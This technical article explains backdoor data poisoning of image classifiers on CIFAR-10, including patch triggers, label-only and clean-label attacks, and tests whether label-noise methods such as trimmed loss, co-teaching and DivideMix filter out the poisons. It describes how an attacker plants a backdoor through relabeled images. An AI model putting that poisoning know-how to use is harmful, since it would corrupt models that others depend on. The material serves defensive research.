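# Label-noise cleaning and loss-based filtering as defenses against mislabeled backdoor data

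## Backdoors, mislabeled poisons and ordinary label noise

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model so that it produces an output of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. An attacker can do this without access to the model by adding a small number of altered examples, called poisons, to its training data. In the most common version of the attack, the poisons have wrong labels. Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, because the people and programs that label data make mistakes, and researchers have built many methods for finding the errors or training accurate models despite them. Most of these methods look for training examples whose labels have a low probability under a model. The same methods could apply to mislabeled poisons, so label-noise cleaning looks like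 a natural defense against backdoors.

### A dog labeled "cat"

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to mistake dogs for cats whenever a small patch is present. The attacker stamps the same patch into a corner of 250 dog images and changes their labels to "cat". The victim then trains on the whole collection as usual. Because the patch appears only in images labeled "cat", the model learns to predict "cat" from the patch. The attacker can then add the patch to any photograph of a dog to make the model classify it as a cat.

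The 250 altered images are the poisoned examples, or poisons. "Cat" is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 250 out of 50,000, or 0.5%.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) backdoored CIFAR-10 models using marks as small as a single pixel. They tested eight pairs of classes, including cats relabeled as dogs. With only 250 poisons, the models assigned close to 90% of marked test images to the target class. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a model trained on clean data.

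Backdoors are hard to notice because the model remains accurate on clean data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack for deep networks, trained a street-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the sign bore a mark the size of a Post-it note. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested such a model only on clean images would have no reason to reject it.

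Experiments on backdoors therefore report two quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it sends to the target class. If $f$ is the trained model and $T$ the operation that stamps the patch, the attack success rate in the running case is

$$\Pr[\,f(T(x)) = \text{cat} \mid x \text{ is a dog}\,].$$

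The attack success rate does not fall to zero when the backdoor is gone, because classifiers confuse some dogs with cats anyway. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this baseline by training a model on entirely correct labels. It still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. An attack success rate of 6% is therefore a clear sign of a backdoor for trucks and deer, but not for dogs and cats.

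One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the assigned label,

$$\ell(x, \tilde y) = -\log p(\tilde y \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog a 95% probability of "dog" and 2% of "cat". The loss is 0.05 if the photograph is labeled "dog" and 3.9 if it is labeled "cat". Only the label differs, so a high loss can be a sign that the label is wrong. But the loss also depends on which model computes it and what that model has already learned.

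### Wrong labels, triggers, or both

The stamped dogs have both a trigger and a wrong label. This is the standard form of a dirty-label attack, in which the poisons' labels contradict their content.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training data. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, did this by changing only the labels, which a few colluding workers on a crowdsourcing platform could do. This is still a dirty-label attack because the labels are wrong, and the trigger first appears when the attacker uses the finished model.

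An attacker can also use a trigger without mislabeling any data, which is called a clean-label attack. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) slightly distorted images from the target class so that the model would have to rely on the trigger, then stamped the trigger on them. A person checking the labels would find them correct.

### How honest mistakes arise

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by mistake. The literature describes it with three increasingly realistic models, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines formally. Here $y$ is the true class, $\tilde y$ is the label in the dataset and $K$ is the number of classes.

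Random noise (also called "symmetric" noise) flips each label with a fixed probability $\delta$ and picks the wrong class uniformly at random, so with $K$ classes each wrong class has probability $\delta/(K-1)$. At $\delta = 0.18$ on CIFAR-10, a dog image is labeled "cat" 2% of the time and "truck" just as often.

In class-dependent noise, some mislabelings can be more common than others. A table of probabilities $P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$ describes it completely, so every dog image has the same probability of being labeled "cat". The usual way to simulate it on CIFAR-10 comes from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Methods for cleaning label noise have therefore been tested for years on dog images labeled "cat".

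Under input-dependent noise, the probability of a mistake, $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$, also varies with the individual image. Islam and colleagues lowered the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ear disappeared, leaving little more than a silhouette that resembled a black cat. People are much more likely to mislabel that image than a sharp photograph of a beagle.

Human mistakes are of this last kind. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. Keeping a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised the error rate to 40%. Workers who mislabeled an animal mostly chose another animal, and the errors depended on the image in ways that a class-dependent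 table could not capture.

### What sets the poisons apart

Taken one at a time, a poisoned dog and an honestly mislabeled dog have the same defect. As groups they differ in four ways.

Poisons are few, and honest labeling errors can far outnumber them. The experiments above use 250 poisons. Dey and Islam used 1,500, or 3% of the training set, in label-only attacks, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that a 1% poisoning rate was enough for a 100% attack success rate on models of program code. The majority-vote labels that Wei and colleagues collected contain about 4,500 honest mistakes, so if an attacker hid 250 poisons among those labels, there would be eighteen honest mistakes for every poison.

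Mislabeled poisons also usually share a target class. Random noise would scatter mislabeled dogs over nine classes, whereas the attacker labels all 250 "cat", where they make up nearly 5% of the images with that label. However, Gu and colleagues built one backdoor that shifts every digit to the next one up, so it has no single target. Dey and Islam point out that the procedure behind label-only attacks does not force the new labels into one class either, though in their dog-to-cat attack 1,499 of the 1,500 changed labels became "cat". For trucks and deer, the figure was 1,209.

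The third difference is that poisons usually share a feature that the model can learn. Every stamped dog has the same patch, which very reliably predicts the label "cat". Tran and colleagues argue that training favors amplifying such a signal in the network's internal representation of the images. As a result, according to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the representations of poisoned samples align more closely with one another than with those of clean samples in the same class. Honest mistakes share no such feature, or at most a weak one, such as poor lighting. The exceptions are label-only poisons, which contain no trigger, and attacks that generate a different trigger for every image.

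Finally, an attacker chooses which images to mislabel. In the standard attack, the attacker picks dog images at random. Jha and colleagues instead computed a score for every training image and changed the labels that would best steer the victim's training toward a backdoored model.

### The argument for cleaning, in five premises

The case for treating poisons as label errors starts from the fact that both pair an image with a label that doesn't match it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *VDC* that the backdoor patch does not change what the picture shows, so a picture of a dog with the patch added and the label "cat" is as inconsistent as one an annotator mislabeled by accident.

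Turner and colleagues showed how a defender might use loss to find mislabeled poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to compute the loss of every image in a 50,000-image training set that contained 100 poisons. The poisons tended to have high loss. About 20 of them were among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Twenty is enough for a person inspecting those images to discover the attack, because a handful of clearly mislabeled pictures with the same odd patch would reveal it. Automatic filtering would be much less effective, since deleting all 300 images would remove about 280 clean ones and leave about 80 poisons in the training set.

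*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), recommends label auditing against dirty-label attacks. It lists confident learning, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate which labels are likely wrong, as a way to select examples for human review or automatic removal. For attackers who vary their labeling, it adds co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other. It advises combining such tools with other defenses, because poisons made to resemble the target class can get past them.

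The resemblance between poisons and mistakes does not settle whether any of this works. Zhu and colleagues themselves found that existing detectors for noisy labels did poorly on poisons, and the reverse. To get from "poisons are mislabeled" to "cleaning the labels removes the backdoor", a defender needs all of the following:

1. Each poison has a label that its content contradicts.
2. The model that judges the poison disagrees with that label, meaning that it gives the label a low probability or favors another class.
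3. The score computed from this disagreement ranks the poisons above hard clean examples, which are correctly labeled but difficult to classify.
4. Deleting the top of the ranking leaves too few poisons to plant the backdoor.
5. The attacker cannot redesign the poisons to escape.

Premise 1 concerns only the data, and a careful person could check it by looking at the examples. Premise 2 also depends on a model, and defenders have several options. Turner and colleagues used a model trained on trusted images. A defender without trusted images might use the model being trained on the suspect dataset, or a pretrained network that was not trained on the suspect labels.

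Premise 2 can hold without premise 3. Suppose the judging model gives every stamped dog only a 10% chance of being a cat, for a loss of 2.3. The model does disagree with the cat labels, but if 3,000 faded or oddly cropped photographs with correct labels have a loss above 2.3, a filter that deletes the 1,000 examples with the highest loss will not remove a single poison. Honest labeling mistakes can also rank above the poisons. Deleting them does no harm, but each one counts toward the 1,000 deletions.

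Premise 4 requires that few poisons survive the filter, which a high detection rate does not guarantee. If an attacker plants 1,250 poisons and the filter removes four-fifths of them, 250 remain, as many as Tran and colleagues needed for an attack success rate of nearly 90%. The test is to train a new model on the data the filter kept and measure the attack success rate again.

Premise 5 has no counterpart in research on ordinary label noise, because annotators do not change which images they mislabel in response to a filter.

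## Keeping the low-loss examples: trimmed loss, co-teaching and DivideMix

A defender who has no trusted images can still get evidence from the suspect dataset by looking at which examples a network learns late. Small-loss selection uses this signal by training only on the examples with the lowest current loss, on the assumption that their labels are correct. Timing matters because a large network that trains for long enough will fit every label, right or wrong, after which a low loss is no evidence that a label is correct.

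### Why networks learn correct labels first

If half of the labels in CIFAR-10 are replaced with random wrong ones, 2,500 of the 5,000 dog images keep the label "dog", and about 278 get each of the nine other labels. Every training step adjusts the network's weights to fit the labels in a small batch of images. The correctly labeled dogs all push the network to associate fur, snouts and floppy ears with "dog", so their effects add up. The mislabeled dogs push the same features toward nine different classes, so their effects largely cancel. The network therefore first learns to predict "dog" for all 5,000 images, which gives the mislabeled ones a high loss. To lower that loss, it has to memorize details of individual images, which takes many more epochs (passes through the training data).

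Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) based *Co-teaching* on this "memorization effect". In their experiments on handwritten digits, the test accuracy of an ordinarily trained network first rose to a high level, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, test accuracy was 49% after 200 epochs of ordinary training.

Wrong labels cancel out less when they are the same. Han and colleagues also tested "pair flipping", in which 45% of each class gets the label of one particular other class. If 2,250 of the 5,000 dogs are labeled "horse", the correct label leads by only 500 images, compared with more than 2,200 when half of the labels are wrong at random.

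Poisons all teach the network the same association. In the running example, 250 stamped dogs push it to associate the patch with "cat", and no image pushes it to associate the patch with another label. The network learns this association more slowly because the stamped images are rare. A batch of 128 images contains 0.64 stamped dogs on average and about twelve ordinary ones, so for the first few epochs the dog in a stamped image may influence the network more than the patch does. Early learning therefore gives the defender a head start of unknown length, which probably shrinks as the attacker adds poisons or makes the trigger more conspicuous. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that other researchers found poisons typically have a lower training loss than clean examples, so in some attacks the head start may not exist at all.

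In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, 40% systematic errors (every mislabeled image of a class gets the same wrong label), or 250 backdoor poisons. After each epoch, they measured how often the network predicted an example's label in the dataset. In all three cases, it did so more often for clean examples than for bad ones early in training.

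### Trimmed loss

Their defense adapts an idea from robust statistics. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the total loss on all $n$ examples. The trimmed-loss estimator chooses the parameters and a subset of the examples together, so that the loss on that subset is as low as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(x_i,\tilde y_i).$$

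Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples to keep. In linear regression this estimator can tolerate bad data in up to half of a large sample. Finding the exact solution is intractable in general, even for linear regression, because the number of possible subsets is enormous. Shen and Sanghavi's algorithm, Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization, approximates it by alternating between the two choices:

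1. Train a model on all $n$ examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example under that model and keep the $\alpha n$ examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train a new model on the examples just kept. In the experiments with deep networks, this model starts from fresh random weights.
4. Return to step 2 and rank all $n$ examples again, for a fixed number of rounds.

An example that the algorithm drops in one round can come back in the next, because step 2 always ranks the whole dataset.

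With a deep network, minimizing the objective would not by itself find the clean examples. A network that can fit any labels can bring the loss of almost any subset close to zero, even one that includes poisons, so many subsets are nearly tied for the minimum. Step 2 favors clean examples because it ranks the examples before the network has finished training. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stop the early rounds before the network has had time to fit the bad labels.

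The method works well on ordinary label noise. With 40% systematic label errors in CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 62% under ordinary training to 81%, while a network trained only on the correctly labeled images reached 90%. With 30% random errors, it rose from 74% to 88%, compared with 91% for training on only the correctly labeled images. In these experiments, Shen and Sanghavi set $\alpha$ five percentage points below the true share of clean examples to simulate a defender who knows that share only roughly.

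### What the theorem covers

Shen and Sanghavi also prove that the algorithm converges, but for models much simpler than deep networks. In the basic version, a fixed and known function $\phi$ turns each input into features, and the correct output is a linear function of those features plus a little random noise:

$$y=\phi(x)^\top\theta^\star+e.$$

In a bad example, $y=r+e$, where $r$ can be any value at all, including one that an adversary picked. Provided that the clean share is high enough, that $\alpha$ is below it and that there is enough data, each round with high probability satisfies

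$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\|\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\| + \text{a term proportional to the noise in } e.$$

So the error at least halves each round until it reaches a floor that more data does not remove. The analysis also extends to generalized linear models, in which the output is a known increasing function of the linear score. Another theorem covers bad examples that follow their own linear rule, which is closer to systematic mislabeling. Its guarantee is weaker because the algorithm may not converge to the correct rule unless it starts close enough to it.

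These theorems don't cover a dog image stamped with a trigger patch, because they assume that bad examples have wrong outputs but normal features, and the patch changes the features as well. One of the technical conditions rules out triggers more directly. It requires every large subset of the examples to vary enough in every feature to determine the model's weights. If one feature records whether the patch is present, it is zero in all but the 250 poisoned images. A large subset without those images can't determine that feature's weight, so the condition fails.

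The same example shows how trimming could fail. A linear model can use the weight on the patch feature to fit the 250 poisons closely without changing its output for any other image. The poisons then have a low loss, so the algorithm keeps them. Label-only backdoors come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions because they leave the inputs untouched, but the theorem assumes fixed features, and a deep network learns its features from the bad labels.

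### The backdoor experiment

Whether trimming works on a real trigger is therefore an empirical matter, and Shen and Sanghavi tested it on CIFAR-10. They followed the procedure of Tran and colleagues, with a small X or L as the mark. The poisons amounted to 5% of the target class, or 250 images. The defense kept 98% of the data in each round ($\alpha=0.98$), with four early-stopped rounds and then one full round of training. The paper gives results for four pairs of classes:

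| Poisons | Mark | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, trimmed loss | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trimmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles labeled "bird" | X | 97.5% | 0.1% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Trucks labeled "deer" | X | 96.3% | 0.6% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Frogs labeled "airplane" | L | 98.1% | 1.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Birds labeled "ship" | L | 97.9% | 1.2% | 90.2% | 89.7% |

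This is about as good as a defense can do. It also meets the test in premise 4, since the final model trained only on the data the filter kept and the backdoor was gone.

The filter had plenty of room for error. Keeping 98% of 50,000 images means discarding 1,000, four times the number of poisons. The filter would remove any poison with a loss in the top 2%, even if some clean images had higher losses. A random choice of 1,000 images would include five poisons on average. If the filter caught all 250, it also discarded 750 clean images, or 1.5% of the training data, which explains why clean accuracy hardly changed.

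Repeating the process also helps, because each poison that the filter removes weakens the link between the mark and the target class in the next model. The remaining poisons then have a higher loss, so more of them end up among the discarded 1,000. But if the first model has already learned the mark, the poisons have some of the lowest losses in the dataset, so the filter keeps them and the next model learns the mark again.

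This is probably why early stopping was essential. Shen and Sanghavi report that without it "the performance is poor", though they give no figures. The number of epochs is therefore critical, but a defender has no obvious way to choose it, and the same is true of $\alpha$. For ordinary label noise, Shen and Sanghavi recommend cross-validation, in which the defender tries several values and keeps the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. But a backdoor barely affects that accuracy. In the table, the clean accuracies of the backdoored automobile model and the repaired one differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so cross-validation could not have told them apart.

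The choice of classes also made the task easier. Automobiles look nothing like birds, and trucks look nothing like deer, so the poisons will have a high loss in a half-trained network. But such a network often confuses dogs with cats, so many correctly labeled cats and dogs would have a high loss too. The results for the four pairs do not show that the defense would work equally well on the running example.

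The training set also contained no honest mistakes. If an attacker hid the 250 poisons among the 4,500 or so mistakes in Wei and colleagues' majority-vote labels, and the two groups had similar losses, a filter that discarded 1,000 images would catch only about 53 poisons, leaving nearly 200. To catch them all, the defender would have to discard at least 4,750 images, or 9.5% of the data. CIFAR-10 can spare that many. In Shen and Sanghavi's experiment with 10% systematic errors, the filter discarded 15% of the images and test accuracy still rose from 86.6% to 90.0%. However, they tested honest mistakes and backdoors separately.

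### Co-teaching

Trimmed loss is vulnerable even to accidental label errors, because the model that selects the data is also trained on it. If a network happens to keep a mislabeled image, training on that image lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to keep it again. Restarting from fresh weights weakens this loop but requires training a network several times.

Co-teaching trains two networks at once instead. Han and colleagues give them the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 images:

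1. Each network computes its own loss on all the images in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest loss.
3. Each network then trains on the images that the other one selected.

The share of images that the networks discard rises during training. In epoch $T$ they keep the fraction

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right).$$

Han and colleagues used $T_k=10$ and set $\tau$ to the noise rate, which they assumed the user would know or could estimate. With half of the labels wrong, the discard rate rises to 25% by epoch 5 and stays at 50% from epoch 10 on. They reasoned that a new network is bad at identifying wrong labels, but training on them does little harm at first because the network has not begun to memorize them. It gets better at identifying them as training continues, and they have to be discarded before it memorizes them.

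On CIFAR-10 with 50% random errors, co-teaching reached 74% test accuracy, compared with 71% for a single network that selects its own low-loss examples and 49% for ordinary training. Co-teaching's second network helped much more with 45% pair flipping, where accuracy was 73% with co-teaching and 58% with the single-network method.

Swapping selections helps because a network's mistakes directly affect the other network's training, not its own. If network A mistakenly keeps a mislabeled photograph, network B trains on it even if B would have rejected it, and B may start to memorize it. A's loss on the photograph does not fall as a direct result. The error reinforces itself only if both networks keep the photograph. Because the networks started from different weights, they tend to make different mistakes, and an odd photograph that has a low loss under A will often have a high loss under B.

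With a trigger, the two networks no longer make independent mistakes. Suppose A keeps one stamped dog and passes it to B. B learns a little about the patch from that image, which lowers its loss on the other 249 stamped dogs. B is then more likely to keep some of those and pass them to A, which learns about the patch in turn. Honest labeling mistakes don't spread this way because each one teaches a network about only one image. Once both networks associate the patch with "cat", both give the poisons a low loss, so it makes no difference which network selects the examples.

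Co-teaching may still work against backdoors. If the discard rate rises before either network has learned the patch, both will drop the stamped dogs, much as the early-stopped rounds of trimmed loss do. But co-teaching has less protection than trimmed loss if the discard rate rises too late. It trains on nearly all of the data in the first epochs, including the poisoned examples, and never restarts from fresh weights, so the networks can retain what they have learned about the patch.

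The discard rate would also need adjusting. Setting it to the poisoning rate of 0.5% would drop less than one image per batch. A rate of 2%, as in the trimmed-loss experiment, would drop two images per batch of 128. Because poisons are spread unevenly, some batches contain three or more, so about a dozen poisons would get through in each epoch even with perfect ranking. Trimmed loss avoids this problem by ranking the whole dataset at once.

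### DivideMix

Both of these methods need to know roughly how much of the data is bad. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, estimate it from the losses themselves. After a warm-up of ten epochs on all of CIFAR-10, their method fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of the training examples, on the theory that correctly labeled examples cluster around a low loss and mislabeled ones around a higher loss. The probability that example $i$ is clean is the probability that its loss $\ell_i$ came from the lower curve:

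$$w_i=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)},\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two curves, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their centers, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their widths. The method treats examples with $w_i$ of at least 0.5 as clean and the rest as suspect, and it repeats the split every epoch.

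DivideMix also trains two networks, and each one uses the split that the other produced, for the same reason as in co-teaching. It does not delete the suspects but throws away their labels and goes on using the images as unlabeled data. For the examples that count as clean, it blends the given label with the network's own average prediction $p_i$ on altered copies of the image:

$$\bar y_i=w_i\,\tilde y_i+(1-w_i)\,p_i.$$

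A doubtful label therefore has less influence than a trusted one. But if the networks have learned the patch, a stamped dog has a loss near zero and $w_i$ is close to 1, so the label "cat" stays almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues ran into a related problem with ordinary label noise. The warm-up works for random errors, but when they relabeled 40% of the images in certain classes as similar classes, such as deer as horses, the network fitted the wrong labels within the ten warm-up epochs. It became so confident that most examples had a loss near zero, and the two bell curves could no longer separate clean examples from mislabeled ones. To spread the losses out again, they penalized confident predictions during the warm-up.

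In Li and colleagues' experiment, a network learned to label deer as horses within ten epochs, even though most deer still had the right label. A backdoor patch predicts its target class far more reliably than a deer's appearance predicted "horse", although poisons are much rarer than the mislabeled images in that experiment. DivideMix's confidence penalty spreads out the losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the poisons will have high losses, so DivideMix may miss them.

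The mixture may also have trouble when there are few poisons. With 250 poisons in 50,000 images, the cluster that the upper curve is meant to fit would contain 0.5% of the data, and thousands of correctly labeled but difficult images would probably determine the curve's position. That might not matter much, because clean images that DivideMix flags by mistake stay in training without their labels. As long as the poisons had a high loss, a broad upper group would include them along with the difficult images.

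### Noisy-label algorithms at high poisoning rates

Published tests of co-teaching or DivideMix on backdoors are hard to find, because papers that introduce backdoor defenses tend to compare them with other backdoor defenses. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) compares its defense with four others and *NT-ML* (2025) with five, and none of these is a method for training on noisy labels. Label-noise learning does appear as a component of backdoor defenses, for example as a way to pick out an initial set of suspicious examples in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023).

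The closest thing to a direct test involves three other noisy-label algorithms. Self-paced learning drops the images with the highest loss from each batch, so it is essentially co-teaching with one network. Provable Robust Learning drops the images with the largest loss gradient at the network's output. Bootstrapping keeps every image but replaces each label with a blend of the original label and the network's prediction.

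The attack in these experiments was much heavier than a typical backdoor attack. It systematically changed the labels of 15% to 45% of the CIFAR-10 training images, across all classes, and added a trigger to each of those images. The trigger was either a black-and-white checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels or a faint noise pattern over the whole image. Training ran for 100 epochs, and the results are averages over the last ten. The experiments did not use early stopping, on the grounds that a defender without clean validation data would not know when to stop.

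The table shows how many triggered test images the network still classified correctly at a poisoning rate of 15%. Higher is better, unlike with attack success rate. The "minimax" rows show results for a modified version of each algorithm.

| Training method | Checkerboard | Noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Bootstrapping | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Self-paced learning | 34.6% | 11.6% |
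| Provable Robust Learning | 81.7% | 6.4% |
| Bootstrapping, minimax | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| Self-paced learning, minimax | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Provable Robust Learning, minimax | 80.2% | 79.7% |

In their original form, the algorithms mostly failed. The one clear success was Provable Robust Learning against the checkerboard, but at a poisoning rate of 25% its score fell to 46% and varied widely between runs. Self-paced learning dropped to 11% at that rate. These algorithms can cope with ordinary label noise at rates of up to 45%, so the failures were due to the triggers and not just the number of wrong labels.

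Self-paced learning and trimmed loss use the same criterion, yet trimmed loss removed the backdoor almost completely in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment. Differences in poisoning rate and early stopping probably account for most of the gap. At a 15% poisoning rate, a batch of 128 images contains about 19 poisons, so the trigger appears thirty times as often as it would at 0.5% and the network has much less time to learn the content first. These networks also trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, and Shen and Sanghavi's own defense did poorly without it, even with 250 poisons.

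The minimax modification tries to stop the network from using the trigger at all. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like but assumes that it changes the image only slightly. So the network trains on images with the most harmful small change $c$ added to them:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\|c\|\le\rho}\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+c),\,y_i\big).$$

The limit $\rho$ caps the size of the change. A network that gives the right answer under every change within this limit also gives it when the change is the trigger. The formula requires the correct labels $y_i$, which the defender does not have, so the noisy-label algorithm filters each batch twice, once before the search for the harmful change and again before the network trains on the altered images. If the modification works as intended, the network cannot easily use the patch to fit a stamped dog to its wrong label. The loss then stays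 high, as it would for an ordinary mislabeled dog, and the filter can catch the image.

With adversarial training, a standard technique that trains on altered images without any label filter, the model correctly classified 67% of the checkerboard images and 65% of the noise-pattern images. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the altered images, and the rest from the filter. Bootstrapping did not help against the checkerboard, possibly because it keeps every poisoned image in the training set and only softens the label.

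A theoretical bound supports the approach. It limits the error on triggered images to the training loss under the harmful change, plus a term for ordinary generalization error, plus

$$L\,(2\rho+\varepsilon\rho),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can change when the image changes. Raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 45% increases this last term by only about 14%, while doubling the size of the trigger that the defender has to allow for doubles it. The bound therefore says little about large triggers, and the checkerboard is one of them. The experiments set $\rho$ to 0.05, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black or white square can change a pixel by many times that amount. The success against the checkerboard is an experimental result that the theory does not explain.

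Another comparison is hard to explain. Provable Robust Learning classified 81% of the checkerboard images correctly when the filter was used only in the search for the harmful change, but 3% when it was used only in the training step, far less than adversarial training with no filter.

The protection lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the checkerboard at 15%, the minimax version of Provable Robust Learning scored 80% on ordinary test images, compared with 85% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it scored 47%, compared with 52%.

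## Whether poisoned examples have high or low loss

Trimmed loss worked in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment because half-trained networks gave the poisons a high loss. Other researchers have built defenses on the opposite observation, that networks learn poisons faster than clean examples, so an unusually low loss suggests poisoning. Both findings come from similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. This conflict matters for premise 2, which requires the judging model's predictions to differ from the poisons' labels.

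### Nine attacks with fast-falling loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each and training a separate network for each attack. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

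The nine attacks included BadNets, the patch attack by Gu and colleagues; Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image; and Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image. They also included clean-label attacks, where low loss is less surprising because the network doesn't have to learn a wrong label.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how easy a trigger is to learn. A trigger gives the network one reliable cue for the target class, whereas the clean images of a class vary widely and some are hard to classify. They argue that attackers can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned examples. In their plots, the loss fell faster for stronger attacks, and also for BadNets when they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% and then to 10%.

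Li and colleagues knew of the trimmed-loss result and replied that Shen and Sanghavi had tested only simple, BadNets-type attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets is one of the nine attacks and its loss was also near zero after two epochs. Two other features of the experiment probably mattered more. Li and colleagues poisoned 5,000 images instead of 250, so the trigger appeared twenty times as often in each epoch. They also created the backdoors without random cropping or other data augmentation because, they said, augmentation weakens the attack.

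### An illustration with a linear classifier

A toy model shows how the poisoning rate and trigger strength can determine which group has the lower loss. The model is only an illustration and does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose there are two classes, cats (+1) and dogs (−1), and each image has two features. The content feature is $m$ for a cat and $-m$ for a dog, so a larger $m$ makes the classes easier to tell apart. The trigger feature is $a$ if the image has the patch and zero if it doesn't. A fraction $r$ of the training images are patched dogs labeled "cat", and all other labels are correct.

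| Training example | Content | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | $m$ | 0 | +1 |
| Clean dog | $-m$ | 0 | −1 |
| Stamped dog | $-m$ | $a$ | +1 |

A linear classifier multiplies the content by a weight $w_c$ and the trigger by a weight $w_t$, adds the products, and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. The margin is the sum times the label, and it is positive when the prediction matches the label. The cross-entropy loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, falls as the margin grows.

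Training starts with both weights at zero, so all examples have the same loss. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are

$$w_c=\frac{\eta}{2}(1-2r)\,m,\qquad w_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,r\,a.$$

The clean examples, a share $1-r$ of the data, push the content weight up, and the poisons push it down, which leaves a net push of $1-2r$. Only the poisons affect the trigger weight. The margins are now

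$$\text{clean: }\ \frac{\eta}{2}(1-2r)\,m^2,\qquad \text{poison: }\ \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\,r a^2-(1-2r)\,m^2\right].$$

The poisons therefore have a lower loss than the clean examples only if

$$r a^2 > 2(1-2r)\,m^2.$$

With $m=1$, the trigger has to be at least this strong:

| Poisoning rate | Threshold for $a^2$ | Threshold for $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 396 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 196 | 14 |
| 5% | 36 | 6 |
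| 10% | 16 | 4 |

A trigger of strength 10 would therefore give the poisoned examples a low loss at a poisoning rate of 10% and a high loss at 0.5%. Li and colleagues used the first rate and Shen and Sanghavi used the second, so the two groups could have seen opposite results even with the same trigger.

The threshold also depends on the classes. If cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than trucks and deer, with $m=0.5$ instead of 1, the threshold for $a^2$ at a 0.5% rate falls from 396 to 99. The content of a stamped dog image is then weaker evidence against the label "cat", so a weaker trigger can outweigh it. This is another reason to doubt that trimmed loss would work as well on the running example as it did on trucks labeled "deer".

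In the toy model, whichever group has the higher loss after one step keeps it for the rest of training. Whenever the two groups have equal losses, each example has the same influence on the weights as at the start, so the next small step lowers the poisons' loss more only if the same inequality holds. A deep network can behave differently because it learns its features. As it gets better at detecting the patch, the effective trigger strength $a$ grows, and the poisons can go from a high loss to a low one.

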